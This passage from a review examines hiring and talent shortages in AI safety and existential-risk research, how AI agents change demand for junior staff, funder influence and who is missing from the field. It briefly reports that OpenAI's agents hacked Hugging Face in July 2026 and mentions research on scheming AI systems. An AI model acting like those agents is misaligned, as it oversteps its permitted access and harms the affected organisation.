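The interviews with the 18 professionals are good evidence of what the hiring process is like, but much weaker evidence that employers are rejecting people they should hire, because nobody assessed how good the professionals were. Most of them came forward because of the first article, which had described how hard it was to get in. The interviewers also did not separate those who had got in from those still trying.

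Interest from outside the field is high. *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post*, an account by a former Google employee, reports that an appeal to laid-off workers in May 2026 led to 27 calls within 24 hours. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes how a freelance web designer decided to change careers after a video about AI's future. Neither case shows whether employers needed these people's skills.

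### How much difference does one more applicant make?

Even if the field is short of people, an additional applicant adds a lot only if they are good enough, somebody has time to train them if they need it, and the post would otherwise stay empty or go to a much weaker candidate.

#### Whether posts go unfilled

No employer group in existential risk appears to publish how many vacancies go unfilled or how long they stay open. The nearest figures come from animal advocacy. In the discussion of Ball's article, a staff member at a careers organisation for that movement reported that employers had readvertised 18% of about 380 "high-impact" jobs between 2021 and 2024, compared with 2.5% of other jobs. But the organisation defined high-impact jobs partly by whether they needed scarce skills, so their higher rate is unsurprising.

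Some AI safety posts stay empty for months. Several career-changers had heard employers say that they would rather leave a post vacant than risk appointing the wrong person. A suitable applicant could then add the full value of the job, because the post would otherwise have stayed empty. But a long vacancy is poor evidence that nobody suitable has applied if it lasts because the employer is very cautious.

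#### Whether the applicant is good enough

The number of applications is weak evidence about whether the field is short of people. One person in the same discussion was sure that at least 800 of Open Philanthropy's 1,200 applications were hopeless, many of them automated, but didn't explain how they knew. That would leave at most 400 serious ones. A manager at 80,000 Hours had run five hiring rounds there with between 91 and 137 applicants each, so even well-known organisations don't always attract very large numbers.

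Estimates of the number of strong applicants vary widely. The residency's organisers say many generalist jobs attract five at most, while one hiring manager in the career-change interviews routinely found at least 20 who seemed ready to advance. Both could be accurate for different posts, but a jobseeker cannot tell from an advertisement how many strong applicants a post will attract.

#### How much worse the next-best candidate is

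In a 2024 survey, leaders in effective altruism estimated how much more valuable their preferred candidate was than their second choice. The median estimate was $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. Ball dismissed the results because, by her count, only seven people had answered. A reader who replied to her article calculated that the gap was about a third of the total value of the job, and doubted that candidates in a large pool differ that much.

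There is good reason to doubt employers' estimates of the gap between their top two candidates. Employers see only what their tests measure, and different questions might have produced a different winner. The same respondent pointed out that even the SAT, a long and carefully designed American admissions test, cannot reliably separate students with close scores. If a second round of tests would often reverse the order of the top two, the real gap is smaller than the employer thinks. However, a researcher who helped run the survey noted that it compared finalists. Somebody hired without such careful selection might have been only the tenth-best candidate, and the loss could be much larger.

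Even if we accept the survey's figures, the expected gain from one more applicant is often small. Suppose 100 people apply for a junior post and each is equally likely to be the best. The gain from one of them applying is the chance of being chosen times the advantage over the runner-up:

1% × $50,000 = $500

Now suppose that nobody else is good enough, so the employer would leave the post empty. If the gap is a third of the job's value, the whole job is worth $150,000. An applicant with a 10% chance of meeting the standard then adds:

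10% × $150,000 = $15,000

That is 30 times as much, even though both posts are junior and the employer might describe either as hard to fill. For a senior post with 100 equally promising candidates, the first calculation would give $2,250.

When a newcomer gets a job, the second-choice candidate may take another job in the field and displace somebody there, who then moves on in turn. This chain ends when someone fills a post that would have been empty or leaves the field. An additional capable person can therefore add more than a comparison at a single employer suggests. But the final gain may be small when hundreds of people are waiting at the end of the chain.

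#### Whether anyone can train newcomers

Whether the field is short of people depends heavily on how experienced those people are. If one senior researcher can supervise four juniors, a group with two seniors and eight juniors has no room for a ninth junior who needs help, however talented. A third senior would make room for four more juniors. MATS's interviews support this reasoning, although MATS does not give a typical number of juniors per mentor.

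It is therefore plausible that one more applicant adds a lot if that person is an experienced research manager or head of operations, but doubtful if they are a recent graduate applying to a popular fellowship. It is also plausible for a few junior applicants who can already work alone, but they are hard to identify in advance. In the discussion of Ball's article, the researcher who defended the survey said there were tens or hundreds of people he would be keen to hire as researchers, but very few who could develop and carry out a strategy by themselves.

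### Open competitions or personal networks

Ball thought the shortage was overstated and that employers were wasting money on long competitions. She argued that if so many capable people were already looking for work, an organisation could interview a few from a shared database or its professional network and hire one who was good enough. She knew someone who had spent eight years at a leading organisation and was now competing with newcomers for a job. She also worried that repeated calls for talent would make the movement look dishonest to people who had believed them.

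Employers replied that hiring through networks favours people who resemble those already inside, while an open round gives strangers a chance. They also said that the best candidate may be someone who lacks confidence. 80,000 Hours staff added that most useful jobs are outside effective altruism, so a surplus of applicants at its best-known organisations does not mean that enough people are working on these problems worldwide. That is true, but it does not answer Ball's complaint about organisations that keep telling people to apply to them.

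They also disagreed about the cost of mistakes. The animal advocacy recruiter estimated that a bad appointment costs three to five times as much as a hiring round. On those figures, hiring through a network, if it cost nothing, would save money unless it led to an extra bad appointment at least 20–33% of the time. Ball put the threshold at 15–20%. Neither side had evidence on how often network hiring goes wrong, and both calculations leave out the more ordinary loss from choosing someone who is merely adequate.

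Ball mentioned a cost of 20,000 for an open round, without giving a source. If that is in dollars, then at the survey's median for junior posts, a round would pay for itself if it gave the employer a 40% better chance of getting its first choice instead of its second. For a senior post, about 9% would be enough. Long competitions are easier to justify for senior posts, if the survey's figures are roughly right.

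The field already uses both methods. Most of the organisations in the career-change project's first round filled generalist jobs mainly through personal connections, and some had tried open hiring rounds with poor results. Relying more on networks would help people like Ball's experienced friend but make it even harder for the 18 outsiders to get hired.

Hiring also takes up applicants' time, which does not appear in any employer's accounts. In the pseudonymous account *On failing to get EA jobs*, Ávila, an early-career applicant, asked employers to save long tasks for later stages and to say what kind of people they had accepted before. Ávila had 18 rejections at the time of writing, mostly in the first round, and by June 2024 had received about nine more rejections and three acceptances. Ávila's record shows that a run of early rejections can reveal little about an applicant's prospects,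 though applicants who never got an offer are less likely to post an update.

### AI agents and the demand for juniors

Junior researchers have traditionally written code, run experiments and cleaned up data for more senior colleagues. AI agents now do a good deal of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, looks at how much they speed up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

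- Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March.
- For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.
- Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of work monitoring training runs but only 25% of work writing the code that runs finished models.

Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so the figures do not mean that agents could do 46% of a junior's job. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which would explain some of the improvement. Other evidence suggests that the models really are getting more useful. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants tried to make a training program run faster, using either a newer or an older Claude model assigned at random. Those with the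 newer model spent about 4.4 hours of their own time to get the result that took the others eight. Everyone in the pilot had an AI model, so it does not measure how much time they saved compared with people working without one.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, and interviewees still complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", though one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

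Agents may save juniors' time but use up seniors' time. If ten tasks would each take a junior three hours and agents complete 46% of them, the agents save nearly 14 hours of work. But someone has to check all ten results to find out which are right, which takes five hours at half an hour each. The group still saves time overall, but if only a senior researcher can do the checking, it takes five hours of the group's scarcest time. Similarly, the employers MATS interviewed said that experienced engineers noticed when AI had designed a program badly, whereas juniors often accepted the code and somebody had to rewrite it later.

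Those employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. When interviewed, they mostly wanted what MATS calls "iterators", researchers who quickly run experiments within an established programme. A majority of the technical organisations expected "connectors", who start new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. The forecast already looks a little too slow, since the interviews took place before OpenAI's success rate doubled. But coding agents also lower the engineering barrier to AI research, which MATS's Ryan Kidd discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, so a physicist with good ideas and weak programming skills might have a better chance than before.

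So far, OpenAI has kept hiring safety staff as AI agents have become more capable. EconoTimes reports that the amount of work OpenAI's staff put into safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. The company attributed the increase to a combination of new hires, transfers and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident in July. The report does not include the number of junior hires.

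Small nonprofits may change more slowly because AI agents are expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices. Over 220 working days, that would be about $530,000, roughly three times the top salary for a research scholar at LawAI. A nonprofit could use agents much less than OpenAI does and still benefit, but they would not necessarily be cheaper than a junior employee.

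Employers who stop hiring juniors may also make their main problem worse. In Fortune (2026), the MIT researcher Andrew McAfee warns companies in general that automating entry-level jobs endangers their supply of future talent. AI safety has few outside sources of experienced researchers, so turning juniors away now could leave it short of mentors in five years. If agents learn to set research agendas and check their own work before then, the field may need fewer mentors too.

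### Biosecurity, nuclear risk and multi-risk research

Almost all of this evidence is about AI safety, the only field Zurek's review covers. But the survey on first and second choices covered effective altruism in general, and the readvertising figures come from animal advocacy. Nobody seems to have published comparable interviews with employers in biosecurity, nuclear risk or multi-risk research.

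Nuclear risk seems to be shorter of money than of people, given the loss of philanthropic funding and the recent government cuts. More applicants would help little unless somebody could pay them. A shortage of people may come later, when the current treaty inspectors retire.

AI safety may draw some of these specialists away. In its call for autumn 2026 fellows, MATS encouraged policy professionals with backgrounds in biosecurity or nuclear policy to apply. The fellowship could help someone whose nuclear job has ended stay in related work, but a biosecurity group trying to recruit the same person would have a new competitor.

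Coefficient Giving says that biosecurity, like AI safety, has more promising projects than people to run them, which is believable given how fast its grants are growing. An epidemiologist may still find it hard to move between the two fields. One person with more than 20 years in public health was told repeatedly that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, and replied that public health staff constantly have to make decisions with too little information and money.

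Multi-risk centres have so few posts that a general shortage of people would be hard to detect. A centre can lose its only specialist in a subject when one person leaves, while a dozen good applicants for the vacant post may find no similar vacancy elsewhere that year.

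## Critical studies: who is missing from the field and how funders shape it

Many employers in existential risk research hire people they already know, and a few donors pay for much of the field's work. Critics think this affects what researchers believe as well as who gets a job. Their argument has three steps:

1. Employers recruit through shared networks, so they select people with shared assumptions.
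2. A few funders reward those assumptions.
3. The field's judgements of risk therefore err in the same direction.

The evidence comes mostly from three academic studies, which look at different parts of the field. None of them tests the whole argument.

### Networks and shared assumptions

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how people in AI safety build a community and produce knowledge, looking at web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions. It concludes that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and longtermists, have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of deciding what is true.

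They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and discovers the forums. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. The same community has influenced the student's beliefs, career and reading.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for research standards, describes the study as an ethnography, meaning research based on observing a community. It reports that Ahmed and colleagues found that close networks and shared jargon gave the community influence but also created a risk that everyone would think alike. Ethnography is good for showing how ideas spread but less useful for finding out how many people hold them, because it could easily miss an engineer who works on AI safety but never visits the forums.

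The surveys of entry routes also support the claim about networks, since respondents in 2023 most often named university groups and 80,000 Hours as influences. Hiring can depend on networks too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that it was "just so much easier" to take somebody he knew than to vet a stranger. The AI Alignment Forum, where many researchers publish, admits new members only after existing ones have come to trust them, even if they already work in AI alignment.

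AI safety researchers also have largely separate networks from AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed more than 6,000 papers and found that researchers connected mostly with others in their own field and that links between the two fields were fragile.

Employers can reply that shared concern is a fair job requirement. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* calls dedication to the cause "critical" for people who recruit others, because dedicated people will find it easier to inspire them. In *casebash's shortform*, the forum writer casebash made a related argument after three people left a forecasting organisation for work that could speed up AI development. The writer accepted that such organisations need staff with different views to counter bias,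 but wanted employers to hire more carefully because departures of this kind damage trust and may put off the organisation's funders.

This is reasonable for some jobs, but caring about a risk is different from thinking it is likely. A forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% may take the danger as seriously as one who puts it at 30%. If an employer treats a low estimate as a lack of commitment, it will turn away people who might have noticed that its own estimate was too high.

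### What funders reward

The best evidence on funders comes from nuclear policy. For *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2025) checked the donor lists, mostly from around 2018, of 45 of the world's top-ranked foreign policy and defence think tanks. They report that all 45 had taken money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapons, governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or both. Companies had given to 58% of the think tanks and governments to 91%. The article puts the share that received both kinds of money at 56%, but the other figures imply 49%, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

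The result is also less striking than it appears. The researchers counted funding from 39 governments, including Japan, Australia and every NATO member, so a small grant from the Norwegian foreign ministry was enough to put a think tank on the list. They usually could not tell whether the money had funded nuclear research.

Their interviews are more informative. In 2020 and 2021 they spoke to nine current or former think-tank staff and four people who managed grants for governments, a weapons contractor and a foundation. They identified three ways in which funders affect research:

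- Censorship, which was rare. A senior researcher resigned after a director cancelled a project, reportedly under pressure from its main funder.
- Self-censorship, which was common. All but one or two of the think-tank staff admitted to it, and one avoided topics that donors or managers would dislike "all the time".
- Filtering, which the researchers thought mattered most. Funders choose which people and questions to pay for, so they seldom need to change anyone's conclusions.

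A former grant manager at the defence ministry of a nuclear-armed country said that paying potential critics was "a good option" for a government that did not want a debate. Another interviewee had worked at a think tank that went bankrupt after its biggest donor, a government protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, suddenly withdrew its money. The interviewee was sure the reason was political, though the government's account is missing.

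The interviews covered thirteen people, some of them suggested by other interviewees, so they cannot show how common these experiences are. Responsible Statecraft (2021) had published similar research on donations and acknowledged that nobody knew how the money had affected the think tanks' work. The interviews partly fill that gap. But in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, their summary for general readers, Egeland and Pelopidas stress that experts with such funding do not necessarily do poor or biased work. They are more worried about the range of views that gets funded.

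Employers in this field differ on whether to accept such money. RAND received well over $250 million from the US government in 2018, much of it from the military. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* takes no money from governments or companies involved with nuclear weapons. Pelopidas's research programme in Paris refuses money from both weapons interests and anti-nuclear campaigners. Pelopidas does accept money from some foundations, and lists a $440,000 grant from the Carnegie Corporation.

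#### Does this apply to AI safety?

Filtering could happen in any field with few funders, because even a donor with no financial interest may prefer applicants who share its view of which risks matter. Unlike missile manufacturers, AI safety's main donors do not sell the technology they worry about, although some have invested in AI companies or made their fortunes in technology.

AI safety offers less direct evidence of this. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calling the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the study of models' inner workings) "misguided". He attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. That is one critic's opinion, and the work may have become popular because many researchers found it promising. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its own interpretability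 work, which suggests large employers can change direction when results disappoint them.

Defenders of the donors point out that new fields need early patrons. Until recently most academics regarded AI alignment as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, so few public funders would have paid for it. In nuclear policy, the Wilson Center reports that the W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations withdrew in the 1990s because they saw few opportunities to change policy, and that Hewlett and MacArthur left more recently for similar reasons. Losing a dominant foundation does not necessarily make researchers more independent. Egeland and Pelopidas expected MacArthur's departure to give governments and weapons companies more influence.

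AI safety researchers can now also get funding from governments and companies, which helps people Coefficient Giving has turned down. But different funders may have similar preferences. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites grant schemes run by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, which both mainly supported technical alignment work. A sociologist could have applied to three funders instead of one and still might not have had a better chance of a grant.

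### Do shared assumptions distort judgements of risk?

The most detailed argument that they do came from two researchers inside the field. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, wrote while Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They analysed the definitions, moral assumptions and methods in the field's best-known texts, and argued that most depend on what they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines three beliefs:

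- Transhumanism: people should explore ways of becoming something better than human, for example by greatly extending their lives or intelligence.
- Total utilitarianism: the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so adding more happy people makes the world better.
- Strong longtermism: in at least some situations, people should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

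Cremer and Kemp think few people hold all three beliefs. They point out that under Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. In the 2024 reprint of their paper, they cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a broader group than utilitarians. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 transhumanists, 90% of whom were men.

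Cremer and Kemp argue that these values affect which risks researchers study. AI may get priority because people can imagine how it might kill everyone. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh at CSER, they would rather ask how much each hazard, including climate change, adds to the total risk. They also want researchers to study the probability of catastrophes separately from the ethics of the far future, and to let ordinary people help decide which risks are worth taking.

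The paper is good evidence about the texts but weaker about the people in the field. Cremer and Kemp did not survey researchers, and an engineer who monitors wastewater for new viruses may never have thought about transhumanism. Some of their criticisms also fit the field less well now. In 2021 they objected that prominent authors recommended research on safe, highly capable AI instead of delaying or stopping its development, but MIRI's leaders now campaign for a halt.

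In a later essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer described the field as "funded, populated, and driven by EAs" and wrote that disagreeing with their core assumptions had become exhausting. Still, the field was not closed to people who disagreed, since two of its best-known institutes employed these critics.

#### Why shared errors matter

*It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, draws on research into how groups make judgements. It argues that diverse groups that are open to outside information do better, and that effective altruists are too similar and too inward-looking.

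A simple calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose 100 researchers estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, many will cancel out, and the average of all 100 estimates will typically be wrong by only one point. Now suppose the researchers have read the same books and talked to the same people, so that any two of their errors have a correlation of 0.25. The typical error of the average is then:

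10 × √(0.25 + 0.75/100) ≈ 5.1 percentage points

Four independent researchers would do about as well. Hiring another 100 people from the same network would hardly improve the estimate, but adding a few well-informed outsiders might.

The calculation does not show whether the field has made such an error, or in which direction. To find out, researchers would have to compare the field's forecasts with actual outcomes and with forecasts by equally well-informed outsiders. None of the three critical studies was designed to make that comparison.

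A paper described in Transformer compares research on scheming AI systems with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The paper takes the risk seriously but warns that a small group of researchers who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

People outside the network can make shared mistakes too. Many academics dismissed AI safety for years, a position that became harder to defend after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Not all the pressures within the field push towards pessimism, either. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. The evidence that people in the field share an error is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they share networks.

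### Independence at companies and donor-funded institutes

Company researchers depend on an employer that sells AI, and institute researchers often depend on a few donors. Companies and institutes both have documented problems, but of different kinds.

A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers and blog posts before publication. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was right. Some researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being relatively well protected from commercial pressure but thought this had probably changed. Both accounts come from former employees, and the first is anonymous, but they describe real control over what researchers can publish.

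The main problem Transformer describes at donor-funded AI institutes is close relationships. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder had worked at OpenAI, later joined the US government's AI testing body and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR has also hired former staff from AI companies and Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts of interest in good faith, and its article does not describe a donor changing an AI safety result.

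Donors may still have an effect. Filtering would be almost invisible, since projects that researchers never proposed leave no published record. And the nuclear interviews show that donors to research institutes sometimes interfere directly.

Donor-funded organisations have also published work that their donors might dislike. Transformer's article criticises the influence of Coefficient Giving, its main funder. The Global Priorities Institute took money from the same funder and published arguments against spending heavily on existential risk. Researchers at an institute may be freer to publish their findings than those at a company, but company researchers have access to models and data that outsiders rarely see.

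The terms of funding probably matter as much as its source. One of Egeland and Pelopidas's interviewees felt safer because the main funder could not easily withdraw support. Interviewees disagreed about whether having several donors helped. One thought it increased intellectual freedom, but another said that trying to please every donor had led to bland conclusions.

### Who is missing

Nobody seems to have published figures on gender, nationality or family wealth for the whole field. The table shows the closest available evidence, which covers only particular groups.

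| Subject | Group | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Effective altruists, 2024 | 69% men |
| Ethnicity | Effective altruists, 2024 | 75% white |
| Location | AI safety and ethics researchers, 2026 | 47% North America, 44% Europe, 9% elsewhere |
| Discipline | AI safety and ethics researchers, 2026 | 34% technical, 28% sociotechnical, 27% governance, 11% normative |
| University | People with promising careers, 2020 | 61% had attended a top-15 university |
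| Need for a stipend | MATS alumni, 2024 | 30% would have taken part without one |

The figures for location and discipline come from Bo and colleagues' survey of 93 people. "Sociotechnical" researchers study AI together with the people and institutions that use it, while "normative" ones work on ethical questions. Many researchers in North America were born elsewhere, so location does not indicate nationality. The team made extra efforts to recruit from disciplines with few participants, so the mix of disciplines partly reflects the survey's design.

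No survey seems to have covered the income of researchers' parents, but cost is an obvious barrier. Cremer and Kemp point out that most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, where living is expensive.

Stipends, housing, remote projects and flexible degree requirements remove obstacles for people trying to enter the field. But none of the organisations that offer them, such as MATS, SPAR and CSER, appears to have published a comparison of who got in before and after it introduced them.

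Such a comparison would also need to follow people after they were hired. If women and people of colour are the first to leave, as a few of MacArthur's nuclear grantees reported, a programme could recruit more of them every year without changing who works in the field a decade later.

### Barriers to research with people

AI safety researchers want to protect people from harm, but relatively few of them collect evidence from people through interviews, experiments or fieldwork. To study this gap, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, mostly recruited through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and interviewed 17 of them.

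Respondents from every discipline valued research with people more than they practised it. They also rated how useful different methods, such as testing a safeguard on users or building an automated test for AI models, would be for studying four risks. In the team's statistical model, sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher than other methods for a serious existing risk. This gap was 0.33 points smaller for future risks and 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers.

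Human extinction was one of the four risks, and respondents saw it as serious but less immediate. For a technical researcher, the predicted advantage of studying people is then:

0.74 − 0.33 − 0.32 = 0.09

Technical researchers would be almost indifferent. Some of this is reasonable, since nobody can run an experiment on extinction. But researchers could study how operators respond when an AI system gives them bad advice in an emergency.

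The main obstacles were practical. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), respondents rated the impact of lack of time at 2.6 on average, lack of funding at 2.3 and difficulty finding participants at 1.8. After losing a major grant, one interviewee could not run a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000, presumably without salaries.

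Technical researchers were also less sure than sociotechnical researchers about which methods to use, and found ethics rules a bigger obstacle. Some had never learned how to do this kind of work. One thought qualitative evidence, such as interviews, might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher replied that you could learn a lot by asking ten people careful questions, but that the field was obsessed with scale.

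On average, respondents did not rate career damage as a major barrier (0.93), but it was serious for some. A woman in a theoretical research group avoided studies with people because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". A doctoral student with an unsympathetic supervisor planned to fit social questions into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. The survey does not show how common such experiences are.

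The sample probably makes the field look friendlier to this research than it is. People who volunteered for interviews were probably already interested, and company researchers were under-represented. Everyone on the research team had done studies with people, which gave them relevant experience but also a reason to think such work is undervalued. The survey also combined safety with ethics, so some respondents may have had little interest in existential risk.

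Bo and colleagues want funders to allow for the higher cost of these studies, and they want fellowships to offer places for them. They also warn against "human-washing", or adding a few participants to a weak study to make it look more credible. Many nonprofits and companies have no formal ethics review for research with people, a problem that more money would not solve. A policy manager at one nonprofit works around this by funding fellowships for university students, whose universities can review the research.
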